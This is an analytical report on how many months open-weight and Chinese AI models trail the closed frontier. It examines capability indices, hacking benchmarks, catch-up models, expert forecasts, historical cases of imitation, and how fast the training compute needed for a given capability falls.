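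Cloutier and colleagues argue that a longer cycle underlies these jumps, in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues distinguish three eras and give each its own set of benchmarks. Within an era, the best model's result on each benchmark counts as 100, and a model's overall score is its average across the benchmarks.

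In the first era, developers mainly made models larger. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 in mid-2023, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's score until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. OpenAI began the second era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it eight and a half months later. The third era is about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues date its start to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook that model after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to match each era's first closed model has halved from one era to the next.

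That conclusion rests on three eras, and the figure for the third depends on which model counts as the era's first. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. In the third era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average, so an open model that has just matched the era's first model may still be months behind the newest one.

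The gap has not closed on the same schedule in other tests. On a private set of machine-learning programming tasks, the updated R1 did not match o1, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview came out.

Observers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues see the gap closing faster, and AISI measured a shorter lag in hacking than in 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was growing. Lambert judged in February 2026 that it was holding at about six months, and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He noted that every four to six months, a new open model sets off talk of a narrowing gap. This mixed evidence does not establish a general trend in either direction.

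### Unreleased models

Outsiders can usually test only the models a developer has released. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11), but warns that this is probably too small because the closed laboratories hold back their best models.

Followers hold models back too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If both sides delay, the lag between finished models is:

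lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Leaders can wait much longer than two weeks to release a finished model. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days before the general release of Claude Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If the leader waits 114 days, a follower that holds its model back for two weeks and appears four months behind is actually about seven months behind (4 + 3.7 − 0.5 = 7.2). Cloutier and colleagues add that such delays are not new, so the delays do not explain why open models now catch up sooner.

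Limited releases make it harder to choose a starting date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks.

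Suppose GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview in this respect at the end of August, when its weights were due. The lag would be about six and a half months counted from the assumed end of training, between four and five months from the April announcement, and about two and a half months from the general release of Fable. Counting from the end of training suits a comparison of what two laboratories can do. The general release is a more useful starting point for defenders without early access, who want to know how long they had a comparable tool before attackers did.

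### Effort, budgets and price

A model's score also depends on *elicitation*, the tester's effort to bring out its best performance. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their performance. Users who have the weights can adapt a model to a particular task, so its performance on that task may improve after the first tests.

Testers also limit the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit can hurt a model that needs more tokens to reach the answer. On its short hacking tasks, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models, so the token limit doesn't explain the four-month lag.

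Equal token limits do not mean equal spending, however. AISI estimated the cost of a single run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

One Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4 Pro. Repeated attempts are valuable when success is easy to recognise and failure does little harm. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A comparison at equal cost would therefore shorten the lag on tasks that the cheaper model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, well within its token limit.

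### Does capability have a unit?

Critics of capability indices make the more basic objection that nobody has shown five points on the ECI to represent the same amount of ability at 140 as at 150. The size of each point is determined by the logistic curve in the formula, which Epoch AI uses by convention. A curve of a different shape could fit the benchmark scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

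The research organisation METR uses a different scale: how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 719. If minutes measured ability directly, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the same update is a gain of 5.4 points, about a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

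Measuring in months avoids part of this problem. A lag depends only on the models' release dates and on which models score at least as high as the follower. Stretching the scale does not change the order of the models, so it does not change the lag. For example, Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 whether the scale is in points or minutes.

The order still depends on the choice of tests, as it did when Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5. Lags read from a fitted trend line and estimates of how fast the frontier is moving also depend on the size of the points. Epoch AI found that the frontier sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, but some of this apparent acceleration could come from the tests. It coincided with a wave of new reasoning benchmarks, which separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. Epoch found the same acceleration in METR's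 task lengths and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but critics argue that those measures may have the same flaw.

The table gives the main estimates from 2026, in months behind the best closed or American models.

| Date | Comparison | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | Open-weight models, average (Edwards and Emberson) | General index | 4 |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro (yaroslavvb) | General index | 2.2 |
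| Spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | Nine benchmarks, two of them held-out | about 8 |
| Spring | Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Spring | Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | General capability | about 6 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 |
| September | Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
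| October | GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (AISI) | Long simulated attacks | 4–5 |

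## How can a lag be turned into a catch-up time?

A follower may take longer than its lag to catch up because it has fewer chips, or less time because it can copy what the leader has already worked out. To turn a lag into a catch-up time, a forecaster has to estimate the follower's speed and how much of that speed would remain if the leader stopped producing anything new to copy.

### A follower that both researches and copies

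Gan's paper of November 2026 combines the two sources of speed in one equation:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

The left side is the follower's gain in capability per month. On the right, everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the part after it is diffusion. The symbols mean the following:

- **F and F_B** are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. The scale runs from 0, for a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.058.
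- **a** is the speed of the follower's own research at time zero, for a follower at level 0. Its value is 0.0016 a month.
- **e^(γt)** is the growth of the follower's research capacity over time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.
- **φ(F_B)/φ(0)** represents the help that AI models give to AI research. It rises tenfold between levels 0 and 1, but over the short stretch the follower has to cover here it rises only from 0.87 to 1.
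- **δ** is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6%. If the follower pulls ahead, it has nothing left to copy and this term becomes zero.

The simplest case is a leader that halts and a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed a. If G is the gap, F − F_B, then it shrinks at a rate of a + δG per month. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

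T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

The ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt is δG/a. With the values above, this ratio is about 3.8 and T is about 15 months. The table shows the gap over that time, scaled to start at 100.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 66 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
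| 6 | 41 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 22 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

The follower closes half the gap in under five months and needs another ten to close the rest. At first, four-fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader. But the leader has stopped advancing, so the follower has less left to copy each month, and by the end it depends almost entirely on its own slow research. If the follower's compute also grows, its research capacity doubles over the first year, and the catch-up time falls from 15 months to 12.

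The table assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, though real copying could be more uneven. A thief who took the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once. But the last techniques a follower lacks may be the ones the leader guards best, in which case diffusion would slow faster than the table shows.

### The same lag with different catch-up times

Gan also varies how much of the follower's speed comes from copying, keeping the lag at six months. The middle column below gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce the follower's own research speed.

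| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | about 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 months |
| none | about 50% | 6.0 months |
| none | 100% | 4.4 months |

The followers in the first four rows start out equally fast, so an observer with only benchmark scores could not tell them apart until the leader stopped. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. It needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because the leader had fewer chips when it made that progress.

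The 12-month figure depends on the 1.7% in the top row, which describes a follower that could do very little alone. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal skill at using it would fall between the second and third rows and catch up in eight or nine months. With no diffusion (δ = 0), the same equation gives about 20 months for the follower in the top row.

Slower copying would delay this follower more than slower growth in its compute would. Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These are different kinds of intervention, though, and the model does not include the cost of either or whether a government could achieve it.

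### Where the six and the twelve months come from

Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs and looked for values of a and δ that reproduce them. The source is a short passage in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Its forecasters put the American lead at about four to eight months and say that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. They estimate, without giving a calculation, that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

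The passage is part of an argument that the United States could slow down for a while without losing to China, and a long catch-up time supports that argument. Readers should therefore treat the estimate as a judgement by people who favour slowing down, though this doesn't make it wrong.

The 81% share for diffusion follows from the same two inputs. If a follower has been keeping pace with the leader but would need twice its lag to catch up after a halt, most of its speed must come from diffusion, the only source of speed that fades in this model. Gan describes the share as implied by the model, not directly measured. It is also sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. The AI Futures Project's own range for the lead is therefore consistent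 with almost any diffusion share above one half.

The scenario also starts in the future, at Level 0. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median estimates for reaching this milestone that ranged from 2027 to 2030. The parameters describe a leader and follower at that point, when AI would already be doing much of the research, so they may not fit the laboratories of 2026.

What the equation does explain well is how a follower can keep up for years without ever catching up. Suppose the leader keeps moving at a steady speed ν (the Greek letter nu), and that this is faster than the follower's own research. The gap then settles at (ν − a)/δ. Dividing by ν turns it into a lag:

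steady lag = (1 − a/ν)/δ

However fast the leader moves, this lag can't exceed 1/δ, or a little over nine months with Gan's value. If the leader speeds up, the gap in points widens, but the follower also has more to copy, so the lag in months hardly changes. The record fits this only roughly. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, but the longest lag was 14 months. A steady lag also wouldn't prove that a follower depends on copying, because a follower whose own research sped up as much as the leader's would keep a steady lag too. Only a long halt by the leader would show which explanation is right.

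### Extending past trends

Most published forecasts contain no such mechanism. The forecaster draws a line through past results and extends it.

Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a post on an AI company's blog, estimated a catch-up time by extrapolating the lag itself. Its lag for open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after the post. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index. A straight line fitted to a shrinking lag must eventually reach zero and then go negative, and the method doesn't account for why the lag was shrinking or whether the cause would last.

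It is safer to extend the trend in each side's capability scores and see when the follower's line reaches the target. scaling01 did this in July 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the ECI, so scaling01 converted it to 161 points, with a 90% range from 158 to 166. That eight-point range is equivalent to roughly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

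The dates that came out were as follows:

| Whose trend line | Date it reaches 161 points | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| All leading Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

These dates can't all be right, because the Chinese frontier is by definition at least as high as Moonshot's best model and so can't reach the target ten weeks after Moonshot does. The dates differ because the lines were fitted to different sets of models, and the size of the difference is a reasonable measure of how loosely the data constrain the forecast.

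The choice of index matters even more. scaling01's lines for China and the United States never cross on the ECI, but on Artificial Analysis's index the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because over half of Artificial Analysis's index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, and because that index doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is.

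Progress was faster than in these forecasts. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, 199 days (about six and a half months) after the Mythos Preview announcement. It matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representing the closed frontier of June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had very probably also reached the level of the April preview on this kind of task.

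Hacking is a narrower target than a general score of 161. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had also reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index, the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro's own ECI score may be lower, because Moonshot's models have done somewhat worse on the ECI than on the Progress Index. If it lags by an extra seven weeks on the ECI, as Kimi K3 did, it would score about 162.5, level with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot therefore seems to have reached the target of 161, or come very near it, two months before the date on its own trend line and more than four months before the date for China as a whole.

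One reason is that releases come in jumps, which a fitted line smooths over. scaling01 acknowledged that the method hides breaks in a trend and could disadvantage Kimi K3. thezvi read Kimi K3 the opposite way, observing that its preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, but this also did not indicate that Moonshot would release a much stronger model 99 days later. However, that release was one laboratory's quick success and does not establish that the Chinese trend has become steeper.

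### Counting compute

A forecaster can also work from the leader's inputs by estimating how much compute the leader used for the target model and when the follower will be able to use as much.

Suppose the leader used four times the compute that the follower can put into one training run today. If the follower's compute doubles every six months, it will have enough in 12 months. If better methods also halve the compute required every eight months, an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the wait falls to about seven months. An advantage of this calculation is that it includes the follower's access to compute, which export controls are meant to limit. In the discussion of forecasts by the group Sentinel, one participant expected the Chinese trend to continue by default, but named a chip shortage as the one thing that could physically stop it.

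Forecasters rarely know the numbers they need. Anthropic has not published the training compute for Mythos, and scaling01 could only repeat a rumour that the model has 10 trillion parameters. A laboratory may divide its chips among many experiments and customers, so its total stock is weak evidence of how many it can use for one run.

Counting compute also works less well for forecasting improvements to an existing base model than for forecasting the next generation of base models. A large part of the progress in 2026 came from such improvements. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot did not need a new base model for this advance. A forecaster who expected no advance until Moonshot could afford a larger pre-training run would have missed this one.

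### Asking experts

Forecasters can consider information that trend lines leave out, such as a laboratory's plans or an expected shipment of chips. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters estimated when an open model with Mythos-level capabilities would arrive, and their average answer was 15 December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so if AISI's comparison counts as reaching that level, the average was only six weeks too late. But their combined 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028. That range fairly reflected what they knew, but it would have been little use to a government deciding how quickly to patch its networks.

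Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. This need not conflict with the December date, because December was an average and March was a date by which the forecasters were fairly confident a model would reach that score. Forecasts like these are easy to misread when someone quotes the date without the probability.

People inside the industry know more but have more at stake. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, which proved correct at least in hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a May estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Applied to Mythos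 Preview, that lag implies a Chinese equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came at the early end of that range.

The experts did slightly better than the trend lines, but there are too few forecasts to show which method is best. Nearly all of them concern the same event, and a different release schedule at one company would have changed the ranking.

### How quickly have others imitated technology?

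Economists and historians have a longer record to draw on. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981), the source of the best-known measurement, compared the cost and time of imitating 48 new products with the cost and time of inventing them, using data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as invention and took about 70% as long.

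This ratio can be compared directly with Gan's model by treating the lag as the inventor's time and the catch-up time as the imitator's. At Mansfield's average ratio of 0.7, a six-month lag would mean a catch-up time of about four months. The 12-month figure implies a ratio of 2, so imitation would take twice as long as invention.

The two can be reconciled, because the imitators in Mansfield's sample were mostly established firms in the same industry, with their own laboratories and factories. They are much more like the follower with equal compute, which catches up in 4.4 months, than the follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Imitation times also varied widely around the average. In about half of the cases, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, imitation cost as much as invention, usually because of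 the inventor's accumulated know-how.

For AI, the study is good evidence that copying usually saves some time, though with many exceptions, and that what the imitator already has matters a great deal. It is poor evidence for any particular number of months. A chemical firm that copied a product had a finished target and could buy a sample. An AI laboratory can also buy access to a rival's released model, but not to one the rival keeps for internal use.

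Governments have also tried to forecast when a rival would catch up, and the standard example of a failed forecast is that of the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950 and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. A CIA memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

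The American analysts understood what a bomb required, but they misjudged the Soviet Union's effort and inputs. They relied heavily on estimates of how much uranium ore it could obtain, and those estimates were too low. Soviet scientists also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies, and copied its design for their first test.

The Soviet case is most like AI when an analyst treats one scarce input as the limit. An analyst who undercounts a follower's chips, or overlooks stolen methods, will make the same kind of mistake. The case doesn't show that such forecasts usually predict too late a date, because it is one famous error and people remember surprises better than accurate predictions. The Soviet programme also wasn't visible in the way that Chinese AI is. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can test, so analysts are less likely to badly misjudge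 the companies' present level, except for models the companies keep secret.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago, which is a more reassuring conclusion for leaders. Before the First World War, Germany had its own dreadnought battleships within about three years of Britain's. China, by contrast, had trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, especially its jet engines, despite extensive espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and its Chinese counterpart, the J-20, in 2017.

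They argue that a modern fighter contains a vast number of parts that interact in ways no blueprint fully records. Engineers learn to manage these interactions through long experience, and much of that knowledge is held by organisations and can't be copied in a file. The same argument applies well to making advanced chips, and it may apply to running a very large training cluster, where small faults can ruin weeks of work.

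The argument that complexity protects leaders applies less well to a finished AI model. A thief who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run it gets a product that works exactly as it did for the owner, but nobody can copy a jet engine that way. The measured lags also differ, at 12 years for the fighter and a few months for AI. If complexity does protect the leaders in frontier AI, that protection has so far been weak, though it could strengthen if more of the important knowledge moves into unpublished methods.

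### What a catch-up estimate has to state

Much of the disagreement over catch-up times disappears once each forecaster states four things:

- **The target.** This may be a score on a named index, a specific skill, or whatever level the leader has reached on a given date.
- **The budget.** It covers the follower's compute, money and people, including how fast they grow and whether the follower is making an all-out effort.
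- **Access to the leader's outputs.** A follower might have published research, a closed model's answers, open weights or stolen weights, and it might lose some of these on the way.
- **The leader's own movement.** The leader may halt, slow down or continue, which changes both the target and the supply of things to copy.

The two estimates examined most closely above differ on all four:

| | Gan's 12 months | scaling01's date of March 2027 |
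|---|---|---|
| Target | The level at which the leader halts | 161 points on the ECI |
| Budget | Own research worth 1.7% of the leader's compute, with compute doubling every six months | Whatever continues the past trend |
| Access | Copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, even after the halt | Unstated, but implicitly the same as before |
| Leader | Stops completely | Implicitly keeps advancing as before |

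## How much cheaper is it to reach a capability second?

The second laboratory to reach a capability usually needs less compute than the first because of algorithmic progress. Published estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

If the compute needed falls g-fold a year, then matching a training run of C₀ operations t months later takes

C(t) = C₀ · g^(−t/12)

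If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, matching a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months, 10²⁵ after 12 and 10²⁴ after 24. The table also includes slow and fast estimates of the rate of decline. Its last column shows how long a follower must wait if it can use at most a tenth of the leader's original compute.

| Yearly fall | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
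|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

After two years, the slow and fast estimates differ by a factor of 400, so a forecaster who picks the wrong rate may misjudge who could afford the run.

### The early estimate and its weak points

The best-known early estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, which later authors usually round to three. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived this estimate by fitting an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the equation, performance depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data, each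 multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows steadily with time.

The estimate covers only pre-training, and the data end before the first reasoning models. The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cited Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

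A simpler method, which doesn't need the equation, is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify, so a single odd pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold (5¹²).

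Ho combines all the methods, allows for post-training, and guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

### Savings that depend on scale

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

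Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the early estimate, which adds up to a 22,000-fold reduction in compute between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed later improvements and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced compute less than tenfold. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

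Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a saving of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year:

- 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6-fold from improvements that work about equally well at any scale

For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be 20-fold, less than the estimated 32-fold saving from better hardware over ten years. If these estimates are right, a large laboratory gains more from a new method than a small one, and a follower with little compute would save less than the headline rate.

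The experiments were very small, though. Ho points out that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The paper also relies on other researchers' estimates for the effect of better data and leaves out post-training.

Better data may help small followers more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Anyone can download these datasets, so a follower doesn't need a large cluster to benefit. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for very large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

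The bias towards large runs may also weaken. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a long-term limit on compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs. Laboratories under export controls have a strong reason to develop such methods.

### Why catching up is cheaper than advancing

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two rates. *Catch-up progress* is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. *Frontier progress* is how much the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute rises as methods improve. Analysts can measure catch-up progress from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used at the time.

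Scher applied the simple line-drawing method to models from March 2023 to September 2025, using levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The yearly fall ranged from 2-fold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60-fold. After also considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

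As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar contrast in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's MMLU-Pro score came from its compute, from methods shared across the field and from its developer's own techniques. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The compute that major developers needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing,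 fell 50-fold in about two years, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to repeat an old result but contributed little to new records. However, 15% is a very modest score, and the fall may be slower for the capabilities that governments worry about.

A follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability, which lowers the cost of reaching that level without raising the frontier. The follower also knows the capability is achievable, so it can risk more effort on it. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary, because a developer in a hurry can use extra compute in place of better methods.

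Some of the measured difference, though, comes from how analysts count. They usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher model. That is reasonable when the question is what a follower has to spend, because someone else has already paid for the teacher, but the follower's costs would rise if the leader stopped offering access. Developers may also tune later models to benchmarks that are now well known. And if many compute estimates are too high or too low, an analyst who always picks the lowest will overestimate the fall in compute.

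Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's results were too scattered for the method to be reliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah conceded that point and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up, but still considered Scher's figures too high. Their forecasts were still close. Scher expected the compute needed to reach one fixed level to fall 20-fold over the year to September 2026, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

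For a follower that can learn from released models, it therefore seems better to assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10- to 20-fold a year than 3-fold or 60-fold. The measured lags allow a rough check. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute and trails by seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, has to make up a factor of ten in seven months, or about 52-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows equally fast, better methods and data have to supply the remaining factor of about ten a year. This agrees with Ho's guess, which is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence because the tenfold compute gap is an assumption.

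### More followers at each level, and leaders further ahead

Falling costs also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given investment buys more performance over time, which benefits everyone, including the leader.

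Their model includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The performance of a finished model is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve with time, so the same performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

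Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP each year, a smaller company with 10²⁵ and a university with 10²³. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year for all of them, the company can match the leader's first model after one year and the university after three. But after one year, the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 10²⁷ at the start, so the company is still behind by a factor of ten.

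The leader loses this advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives the leader a useful advantage on that task. Even without a ceiling, others eventually reach any given dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues argue that the time before they do is valuable for building defences, possibly with the leader's stronger models.

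They also point out that leaders have widened their advantage by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

### What followers have replicated, and how fast

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of replicating a capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Ho, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1. The o1 estimate is based on the assumptions that OpenAI started from its GPT-4o model and used relatively little compute for post-training.

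R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. A tenfold saving in that time would equal a rate of over 600-fold a year, far above any of the general estimates, so the comparison is a poor basis for a trend. R1 also came close to o1 on only some tests.

The often-quoted training cost of about $5.6 million is for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report for V3, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the chip-hours of the official training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that this leaves out earlier research and experiments on design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Experiments can cost more than the final training run. Ho reports that two other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, use much more compute for experiments than for final training.

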